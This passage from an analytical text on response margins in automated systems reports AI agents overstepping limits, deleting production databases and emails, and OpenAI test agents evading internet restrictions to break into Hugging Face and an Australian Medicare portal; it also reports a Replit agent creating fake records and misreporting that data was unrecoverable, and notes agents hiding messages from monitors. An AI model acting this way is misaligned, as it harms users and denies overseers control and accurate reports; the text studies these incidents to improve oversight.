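For the shoe company, T_h is four weeks, but the mistake takes 20 weeks to appear in the sales figures, which is too late however often someone checks them. If someone compares each planned order with last year's sales, the error is visible immediately. With weekly checks and one week to cancel, the response then takes at most two weeks.

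Beer-game players would not have gained anything by checking their stock every day, because an order's effect on it showed only after several weeks. But they could have counted their outstanding orders at any time.

A check can also miss a visible error. If each check has a 50% chance of finding it, people need five checks to be at least 95% sure of finding it. At one check a week, five checks plus a week to cancel take six weeks, which is too long for the shoe company. Checking twice a week would cut the total to three and a half weeks. This calculation assumes the checks are independent, so it fails if the same planner keeps reading the same misleading report.

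## AI agents

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command until the task is finished or something stops it, whereas the language models in the beer game placed one order per simulated week and then waited. Companies use agents mainly for programming, but also for email, purchases and customer records. Some agents have destroyed data within seconds, and one got into a government website without its developer noticing for about two months.

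### What agents change

An agent is slow compared with a trading program. Each step usually takes seconds because the model has to generate text first, whereas Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second. The number of actions per second (a) in the formula dL/dt = n·a·d is therefore small, but the damage per action (d) can be very large because one command can delete a database. The damage per action depends mostly on what the agent has permission to do.

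*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on, which took one of Amazon's cloud services in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The rule that two people must approve such changes didn't stop Kiro, because it had inherited an engineer's access rights.

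The number of agents (n) can grow too, since one person can run several at once. A mistake can also multiply after an agent finishes its work. An agent from Lovable, whose software builds websites, wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked and kept out the rest. Nobody noticed, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

People also take longer to respond to agents because they see less of the work. The user may get only a summary at the end, or an occasional request for approval. One user asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing. The problem was discovered after a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

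A setting often determines whether a person is in the loop or on the loop. The same agent can ask before every command or work for half an hour without asking. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on this configuration, not only on the model. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but people would have no more time to stop those that remained.

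### A study of 695 incidents

Wang's team took its cases from two public collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on 17 June 2026. The researchers searched 3,754 records for 98 agent products, the label "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the linked news reports. They kept 695 and discarded 255 because the system wasn't an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure hadn't arisen between the agent and the people dealing with it.

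They sampled 280 of the records the search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the same share holds for all 2,775 such records, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of the total.

The researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also coded the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in everything the agent contributed, and high if the agent took the lead while the person only delegated, approved or watched. Two of the researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents and agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement on the types of failure was lower but still good, at 0.74 to 0.93.

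Five of the types bear directly on the margin. The last column of the table relates them to the terms used here.

| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) | Part of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 | Detection comes too late |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | Detection and diagnosis take longer |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | Time-to-harm is too short for any response |
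| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 | 17 | People act, but the action doesn't work |
| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | Nobody can undo the damage |

"No timely intervention" means that the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to stop the action before it took effect. This is close to a negative margin. It applied to 54 high-autonomy incidents (22% of that group) and six low-autonomy incidents (about 1%). In the six low-autonomy cases, the output usually reached the public as soon as the system produced it. Apple's news summaries, for example, announced the winner of a darts championship before the final had taken place.

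Wang and colleagues warn that these counts describe the public record, not how often such failures happen in use, and they draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. This caution seems right, especially because a person who stops an agent in time usually leaves nothing for a journalist to report. The collections therefore contain few such cases, and nobody can use them to calculate how often people respond too late.

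The comparison between low and high autonomy has other problems. The incidents span ten years, and the high-autonomy ones are mostly recent, so they also tend to involve newer technology. The link between high autonomy and late intervention follows partly from the definitions, since a person who takes part in every step has more chances to intervene. The high-autonomy group also combines people who approved a plan in advance, and could have refused it, with people who only saw a summary afterwards.

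### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

The shortest time-to-harm in the study was at a company called PocketOS. A coding agent made by Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's test environment. The agent took about nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups stored at the same level, using an access key for the hosting service Railway. The key had been issued for managing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of live data.

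People could realistically have prevented the loss only before the onset, by refusing the command or issuing a narrower key. Drivers in Zhang's data took over in 2.7 seconds on average, less than the nine seconds in this case, but they usually had a signal that meant only one thing. Someone watching the agent would have had to realise that a command in a test job was about to reach live data, and the purpose of the key gave no reason to expect that. Even stopping the agent might not have helped once the hosting service had received the request.

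Losing the backups greatly reduced the margin. With an intact copy elsewhere, PocketOS could have restored most of its data, and its time-to-harm would have depended on how long it could manage without the database, which might have been hours.

### When the stop command doesn't work

In another case, the person noticed the failure quickly but couldn't stop it in time. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment had given OpenClaw, an agent for personal tasks, access to her Gmail inbox. She saw it begin to delete messages in bulk and sent several stop commands from her phone, but it carried on. She had to get to her computer to end the program, and by then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

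She quickly detected the problem, diagnosed it and decided to stop the agent. Nearly all the delay was in t_act, because the working control was on a different device from the one in her hand. If the agent was deleting two emails a second (an invented rate), it would have taken 100 seconds to delete 200. Pressing a working stop button within five seconds would have limited the loss to about ten emails.

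Huang (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a user had told an agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction. Wang and colleagues point out that a rule typed into a prompt has the same standing as any other instruction, so it is much weaker than a hard limit.

An agent can also mislead people about the damage it has done. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a company founder's live database, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. According to Huang, the agent also created about 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told him that the deleted data could not be recovered. If he had believed this, he would have treated the loss as permanent. People who rely on an agent's account of its own failure may need more time to diagnose the failure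 than they expect, because they also have to check the account.

Agents sometimes fail slowly. Over three weeks, customers of an office vending business persuaded the Claude agent running it to cut prices to zero and give away stock, until the business went broke. Someone checking the accounts every few days could have stepped in.

### The Hugging Face timeline

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, except the date of Hugging Face's disclosure, which comes from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

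| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI server |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After the server fails, staff discover the unauthorised access and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
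| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Another alert sounds at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The onset could be 26 June, 8 July or even May, when agents in earlier training runs first got around OpenAI's restrictions on internet access. Both durations depend on which date is used, but the margin doesn't. The first internal data left Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping the test at 17:37 on 19 July. If any loss of another company's data was intolerable, OpenAI's margin was about minus eight and a half days.

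OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the break-in. Its staff correctly traced the activity to the test but decided not to stop it. Stopping it might not have been enough. On 5 July staff took the server offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. They resumed testing two days later, and the agents were on the internet the next day. Knight Capital's staff should have stopped their system before looking for the fault. OpenAI's staff did stop theirs, but they restarted it before they fully understood what had gone wrong. OpenAI says in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' communication with each other. It also concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

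On 19 July, people took about five and a half hours to stop the test after the alert. That may be reasonable for an alert whose cause isn't obvious. But 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, almost three hours before people stopped the test, agents were already reading 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, from OpenAI's own systems.

Hugging Face responded much faster than OpenAI, but it is unclear when it detected the attack. In its post of Thursday 16 July, it said only that it had done so earlier that week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday 11 July. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal "pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests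 that the weekend delayed its response.

Hugging Face diagnosed the attack by using language models to analyse the attackers' log, and says this took hours instead of days. The log contained more than 17,000 events, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 47 hours to read them all. Hugging Face lost some time because the commercial models it tried first had safety filters that couldn't distinguish an investigator's requests from an attacker's and blocked them.

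Parts of this timeline rest mainly on OpenAI's own account. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore leaves out the decision of 27 June and the response after the break-in. The accounts also differ on when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face, which it did as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The date is 16 July in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) and 17 July in OpenAI's report.

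### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took far longer to notice that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed the files on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI informed the government on 10 September, 84 days later.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older tests and training runs because of the Hugging Face attack. Detection therefore took about 58 of the 84 days, and OpenAI took the other 26 or so to tell the government. The company says it wanted to finish investigating and then give a detailed account, but that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

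The message also took time to reach people who could act on it. OpenAI sent it to a public inbox that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked once a day. Someone read it on 11 September. The agency reported the matter to the government's cyber security centre on 15 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. The government's own systems had not detected the access either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted an investigation to find out why.

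Whether people were too late depends heavily on the tolerable loss. If no access to non-public files is tolerable, the agent passed that limit during its visit on 18 June, and no realistic response could have prevented it. If the limit is the exposure of patients' records, the agent apparently never reached it, because OpenAI and Albanese both said there was no evidence of such access. The delay could still have caused harm, because an agency can't repair a weakness it doesn't know about, and someone else could have used it during those 84 days.

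### How people supervise coding agents

The best data on everyday supervision come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with around 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

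Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as people shifting, with experience, from approving each step to letting the agent run while they watch for trouble, which amounts to moving from in the loop to on the loop.

This is plausible, but users may interrupt an agent for reasons other than stopping harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to do the next step themselves. The figures don't measure how often people stopped a harmful action or missed one. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in the more reassuring interpretation.

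If users look only when the agent stops, the length of a turn is the interval between checks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. A hypothetical user with 500 turns a week would have a turn at or above the 99.9th percentile about every two weeks.

In long runs, errors tend to start early but become visible much later. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs, mostly of agents working together on test questions. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run's length. In a 45-minute turn, those medians would mean an error after about 8 minutes that became visible about 30 minutes later.

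A person reading the logs during the runs might have caught many of these errors sooner. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague where some files were. It gave its own account the colleague's name, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

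### Approval fatigue

Asking people to approve every action protects them only if they read what they approve. *Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop paying close attention after many requests. According to an Anthropic analysis, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so those who keep the default setting may see many approval requests.

Running several agents at once adds to the pressure. Suppose each agent works for w seconds and then waits for a review that takes s seconds. One person can keep k agents busy only if the reviews fit into each agent's cycle:

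k·s ≤ w + s, so s ≤ w/(k − 1)

If each agent works for two minutes between requests for approval, a person supervising 5 agents has 30 seconds for each review, and a person supervising 25 has 5 seconds. Slower reviews keep the agents waiting, which does no damage but defeats the purpose of running so many. Under this pressure, even a careful, rested reviewer may start approving requests without reading them.

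Even careful approvals may not prevent harm that builds up over many steps. Huang argues that people approve operations one at a time, while the consequences appear in the overall outcome. Dozens of commands that each look reasonable can together produce a result nobody would have approved.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents weakens the skills needed to do it. They extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents, and add that beginners may never learn the underlying work well enough to recognise a mistake. Experienced developers also adopt shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. If these effects are strong, diagnosis will get slower just as people come to rely on agents for more.

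They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies may treat people's approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues make their argument in a position paper, and their evidence is indirect. They draw on older research into automation, studies of people who use AI for writing and other tasks, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. They cite other work on approval fatigue rather than measuring it themselves. None of this evidence shows how many seconds a year of supervising agents adds to a person's response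 time, or how many more errors the person makes.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while a plan is under way. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often suggests that at least some of them stay attentive, but people can interrupt often and still become worse at noticing serious errors. A better test would be to plant known errors in an agent's work and record whether the same people catch fewer of them over time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting such errors as a check on reviewers.

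Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong too and that people rarely study them in detail. Explanations also don't help someone who has only five seconds to read them.

### Short runs and reversible actions

Most everyday use of agents looks much safer than the incidents suggest. Half of all Claude Code turns end within about 45 seconds, so a person can often check the work before the agent has done much. Claude Code also stops to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

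Anthropic also examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. If an action is reversible, people who respond late may have to do some work to undo it, but they can still avoid part of the loss.

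Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may have intervened less often because they had less need to.

The averages are less reassuring for long or difficult tasks. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, so many long runs will contain none and some will contain several. Most irreversible actions are also harmless, because they are usually things people want done, such as sending an email.

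These figures depend on how accurately Claude classified the actions, since privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data. Claude judged each action separately, with little information about the surrounding systems. It might have missed a human reviewer later in the process, which would make supervision look weaker than it was. It could also have mistaken a permanent deletion for a reversible one if it couldn't tell whether a backup existed.

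## Ways to slow the harm or speed the response

People are more likely to intervene in time if harm builds up more slowly or they respond faster. If neither is enough, a machine has to respond instead. Even when nothing goes wrong, nearly all of these measures delay ordinary work, tie up money or stop healthy systems.

### Devices that lengthen time-to-harm

| Device | When it acts | Cost | How it fails |
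|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The number of actions per minute reaches a cap | Legitimate work waits at busy times | One action is enough to do the damage |
| Cap on total exposure | The money, goods or data at risk reach a cap | Large legitimate jobs need an exception | It measures the wrong quantity or misses one route |
| Buffer | Supply falls short of demand | Idle stock or capital | It hides the fault until it runs out |
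| Staged release | The owner sends out a new version | Most users wait for improvements | The fault doesn't show in the first group |
| Delayed execution | The system issues an action of a chosen type | Every such action is late | Nobody looks at the queue |
| Reversible actions | Someone asks to undo an action | Storage and slower completion | Other people have already relied on the result |

A rate limit caps how fast a system can act. To keep damage within the tolerable loss L* during the response time T_r, all copies of the system together may take at most L*/(d·T_r) actions per unit of time, where d is the most damage one action can do. In an invented example, if a program can refund customers up to $50 at a time, people need 30 minutes to stop it, and the tolerable loss is $9,000, the cap is 9,000/(50 × 30), or six refunds a minute. If ten copies each have their own cap of six, the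 loss can reach $9,000 in three minutes.

A cap on total exposure limits the loss no matter how fast the system acts, but many caps reset. With a daily cap of $2,000, a fault can cost $16,000 if someone checks the accounts only once a week and needs another day to stop the program.

A buffer adds time to respond only if someone watches it. A factory with six hours of spare parts can keep running for six hours after its supplier fails. But if the manager learns of the failure only when production stops, the buffer delays detection by the same six hours and adds nothing to the margin.

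Delaying an automated action gives people time to cancel it. On the Korean stock market, a rule called a *sidecar* holds orders from trading programs for five minutes. *Buy-side circuit breaker activated on Kosdaq after sharp surge on Thursday* (Kim, 2026) reports a case on the Kosdaq, a market for smaller companies. The rule applies there when futures on an index of Kosdaq shares rise by at least 6%, the index itself rises by at least 3%, and both gains hold for a minute. Five minutes is long enough to cancel a mistaken order if someone at the firm is watching and has permission to act.

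Making actions reversible gives people more time to respond before the harm becomes permanent. If PocketOS's hosting service had kept deleted databases for a day before erasing them, PocketOS would have had a day to respond instead of nine seconds. Some actions can't be made reversible, such as sending an email that someone has already read.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that watches computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 the company sent Windows computers a file describing new attack patterns, and the file made them crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated the next day that the file had affected 8.5 million machines, less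 than 1% of all Windows computers. Microsoft dates the release to 18 July because it was still that evening at its headquarters near Seattle.

That is about 109,000 machines a minute if the losses were spread evenly over the 78 minutes. If the tolerable loss were 10,000 machines (an invented figure), the time-to-harm would be less than six seconds. People found and withdrew the faulty file quickly by human standards, but the margin was still about minus 78 minutes.

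Withdrawing the file protected only the machines that hadn't received it yet. Those that had it could crash, restart, load it and crash again, and many didn't stay online long enough to download the corrected version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart them on a wired network, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to delete the file by hand, and an encrypted machine might also need its recovery key. If a tenth of the machines had needed 15 minutes each of this manual work (invented figures), the repairs would have taken about 212,000 hours, or roughly a hundred years for one person working full time.

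CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. More than 97% of its Windows sensors, the copies of Falcon on customers' machines, were online by 24 July. About 99% were online by 29 July, more than ten days after the release. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so they make the repairs look more complete than they were. For example, if a third of all sensors had crashed, 3% still offline would mean 9% of the crashed machines were not yet working.

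CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor software in stages, first on its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It didn't stage the release of files like the faulty one, which it uses to respond quickly to new attacks. According to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), such files now go to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, with a wait after each.

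If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first, it would have crashed 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. But the wait before the next group has to be longer than the response latency. With groups of 1%, 10% and 100% and half an hour between them, every machine would have had the file after an hour, 18 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. With two-hour waits, CrowdStrike would have withdrawn the file before it reached the second group.

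Staged release would leave the last customers waiting four hours for protection against a new attack, and the Akira group has stolen data in just over two. It can also easily miss rare faults. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 machines has a 90% chance of missing it. Some faults appear only later. The software error behind the crashes had been in the sensor since February, but four earlier files didn't trigger it.

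### Devices that shorten response latency

An alarm has to sound early enough to leave time for the whole response. If a quantity rises at rate v towards a limit x_c, and the response takes time T_r, the alarm should sound at x_c − v·T_r or earlier. Suppose a tank fills by two percentage points a minute and must not pass 95%, and the crew needs ten minutes to stop the flow. The alarm should then sound by 75%. Like an early shutdown, an early alarm reacts to small disturbances, and operators may respond by raising the alarm's set point. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, recommends that such changes expire automatically, so nobody has to remember to undo them.

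Under a *stop rule*, staff halt the system when they see a set condition, whether or not they know the cause. This removes diagnosis from the urgent part of the response. Suppose stopping costs C, a real fault loses money at rate r, and diagnosis takes time t. If the chance that the fault is real is p, waiting for a diagnosis costs p·r·t on average, so staff should stop first when:

p > C/(r·t)

If a stop costs $20,000, a real fault loses $10,000 a minute and diagnosis takes 30 minutes, stopping the system before diagnosis is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above 6.7%. Staff should then stop it even if nine alarms in ten are false. Managers can do this calculation in advance, but Knight Capital's managers never did it for the firm's router. The rule fails if staff expect to be blamed for unnecessary stops.

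Staff also need the authority to stop the system and practice in using it. For example, American stock exchanges halt trading automatically if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020, but CME Group had to stop trading in its share-index futures by hand. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and advisers from trading and investment firms, describes how the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call before each halt and CME's staff acted when they heard the announcement.

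They took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. A minute is probably close to the best people can do, because they were expecting the signal and had nothing left to diagnose or decide. A similar problem occurred in options trading, where exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that came in after the halts, whereas CME cancelled none.

### When stopping is unsafe

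People can stop a system more readily if they know it will be safe afterwards. Herrmann distinguishes an emergency stop, which ends the process, from an intervention after which the machine can resume. In his example, a driver sees a group of small children approaching and pauses her car's automatic parking until they have passed. A pause is less disruptive than a shutdown, so people may use it sooner. But any fault that isn't fixed during the pause will still be there when the machine resumes.

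Stopping an automated system is safe only if the stopped system stays out of danger for longer than people need to take over or restart it. A parked car can wait indefinitely, but a drone hovering at 50 metres hits the ground about 3.2 seconds after its motors stop, ignoring air resistance.

In flight, people therefore have to disable the faulty function and keep the rest running. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed did this by switching off the motor that MCAS was using, but they still had to fly the aircraft. A system without a pilot needs a simpler controller that can hold it steady or land it, and this controller shouldn't depend on the part that failed. Switching to it won't help if both controllers use the same broken altitude sensor.

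### Machines that stop other machines

Automatic protection acts without waiting for a person during the fast stage, but it sometimes stops a healthy system. Such a *false trip* can do harm, as when load shedding cuts off customers unnecessarily. Engineers can reduce false trips by using several sensors. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of a false signal on a given day and a 1% chance of missing a real fault.

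| Arrangement | False trip | Missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three sensors can trip the system | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Two of three sensors must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

This calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If one error in ten affects all three at once, perhaps because they share a design mistake, the figure in the last row rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Adding more sensors of the same design would barely reduce it.

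CrowdStrike's checks shared a flaw of this kind. The definition of the file format listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The program that checked new files relied on the same definition, so it also checked them against 21 inputs. Earlier tests missed the mismatch because they accepted any value for the 21st input. On 19 July a file required a specific value there for the first time, and the sensor tried to read an input that didn't exist. CrowdStrike now tests every new file in the component that will read it, instead of relying on the definition.

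Falcon is itself a machine monitor. It loads early when a computer starts, so it can catch malicious programs that start later, and it has deep access to Windows. This access helps it protect the computer, but it also meant that one bad file could crash the whole system.

A monitoring program can also watch an AI agent and stop it. The monitor can read every command faster than a person, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent if it uses a similar language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists agents hiding messages to each other to avoid monitoring as a possible failure, and warns that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. If a monitor checks 100,000 actions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, reviewing the 100 false alerts at five minutes each would fill one person's working day. With ten times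 as many agents, a company would need ten reviewers or would have to let the monitor stop agents without human approval.

Someone also has to check the monitor, because one that has failed silently looks the same as one with nothing to report. FirstEnergy's operators had this problem in 2003 when their alarms stopped working. If a monitor fails silently λ times a year on average and engineers test it every I years, it is out of action about λI/2 of the time. With one failure every ten years, that is 5% of the time with yearly tests and 0.4% with monthly ones. Engineers can also have the monitor send a regular signal and stop the system if the signal is missing, though this adds unnecessary stops.

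### Circuit breakers in stock markets

A circuit breaker halts trading automatically, which gives people time to think. US exchanges introduced theirs after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. Since then, they have several times changed how far the market must fall to trigger the first halt.

| Introduced | First trigger | Usual length of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow falls 250 points (then 12%) | 1 hour |
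| January 1997 | Dow falls 350 points (then about 5.4%) | 30 minutes |
| April 1998 | Dow falls 10% | 1 hour |
| 2012 | S&P 500 falls 7% | 15 minutes |

The early triggers were set in points, so as the market rose, a smaller percentage fall set them off. On 27 October 1997 the exchanges halted trading after a fall of only 4.54%, which the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, the index dropped another 200 points and set off the next trigger, which closed the market for the day. The 10% trigger introduced later did not halt trading in the 2010 flash crash, because the Dow fell only about 9%.

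Under the current rules, a fall of 13% causes another 15-minute halt and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% triggers don't apply from 3:25 p.m.

Individual shares have their own limits. Exchanges prevent trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. These limits can catch a faulty program even if it trades only a few shares and hardly moves the index.

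The market-wide rule had its main test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and funds on time, and all the companies in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. It is less clear how much the halts helped investors. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 companies' shares had started trading. Investors had already had the weekend to think about the news, so another 15 minutes probably added little.

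Whether the halts calmed the market is also disputed. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, because quoted prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed. The WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, also reported evidence that the halts worked. Both groups were assessing their own industry's rules, and volatility might have fallen anyway. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening. But trading also increased, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concluded that the halts helped on balance. The findings are compatible if the disturbance after reopening was brief.

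### Whether an approaching halt speeds up selling

A circuit breaker may also cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. If investors expect a halt, they may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling pushes the price closer to the trigger. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues studied it in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) by modeling a market with and without a breaker.

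In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey explains the mechanism in the model, which doesn't require anyone to panic or make a mistake. During a halt, investors can't adjust their holdings when news arrives. This makes shares riskier to own, so some investors want to own fewer of them before the halt. The price has to fall further to attract buyers, and the selling pressure gets stronger as the trigger gets closer.

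Higher volatility alone can make a halt much more likely. Suppose the index is one percentage point above the trigger with an hour of trading left, and its hourly movements have a standard deviation of half a point. If the index follows a random walk, its chance of touching the trigger is 2Φ(−2), or 4.6%. If investors' nervousness doubles the standard deviation, the chance rises to 2Φ(−1), or 32%.

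Chen's team then examined E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a trigger, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicts. It is fairly well established that these changes occur together, but harder to show that the breaker causes them. A market close to the trigger has already fallen a long way, usually on bad news, and bad news makes prices volatile even without a breaker. There are also few cases close to the trigger. Between 2013 and early 2021, the S&P 500 fell by 6% or more on only five days, all in March 2020.

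The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It argued that neither level seemed to attract the index, which kept falling after the 7% halts and never reached 13%. This is a weak argument against a magnet effect at 7%, because what the index did after a halt doesn't show why it reached the trigger. The group's data include a better counterexample, though only from one day. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07% and then turned back. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought that prices had fallen faster as they neared the threshold, but acknowledged that it was hard to know what would have happened without the breaker.

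In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The exchanges closed early on 4 January and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the breaker after four trading days.

After the 5% halt, Chinese investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them selling until the next day. The American triggers of 1997 were also close together, and the consensus afterwards was that this may have added to the selling. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. The Chinese market had been turbulent since 2015, so some of these falls might have happened without a breaker, but it seems clear that this design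 didn't work.

Studies of limits on single shares disagree as well. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) describes a lack of consensus on whether prices speed up or slow down near a limit. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that prices slow down, especially when falling. This is consistent with what happened in January 2016, because investors can often still trade a share at its limit price, whereas a market-wide halt prevents everyone from trading.

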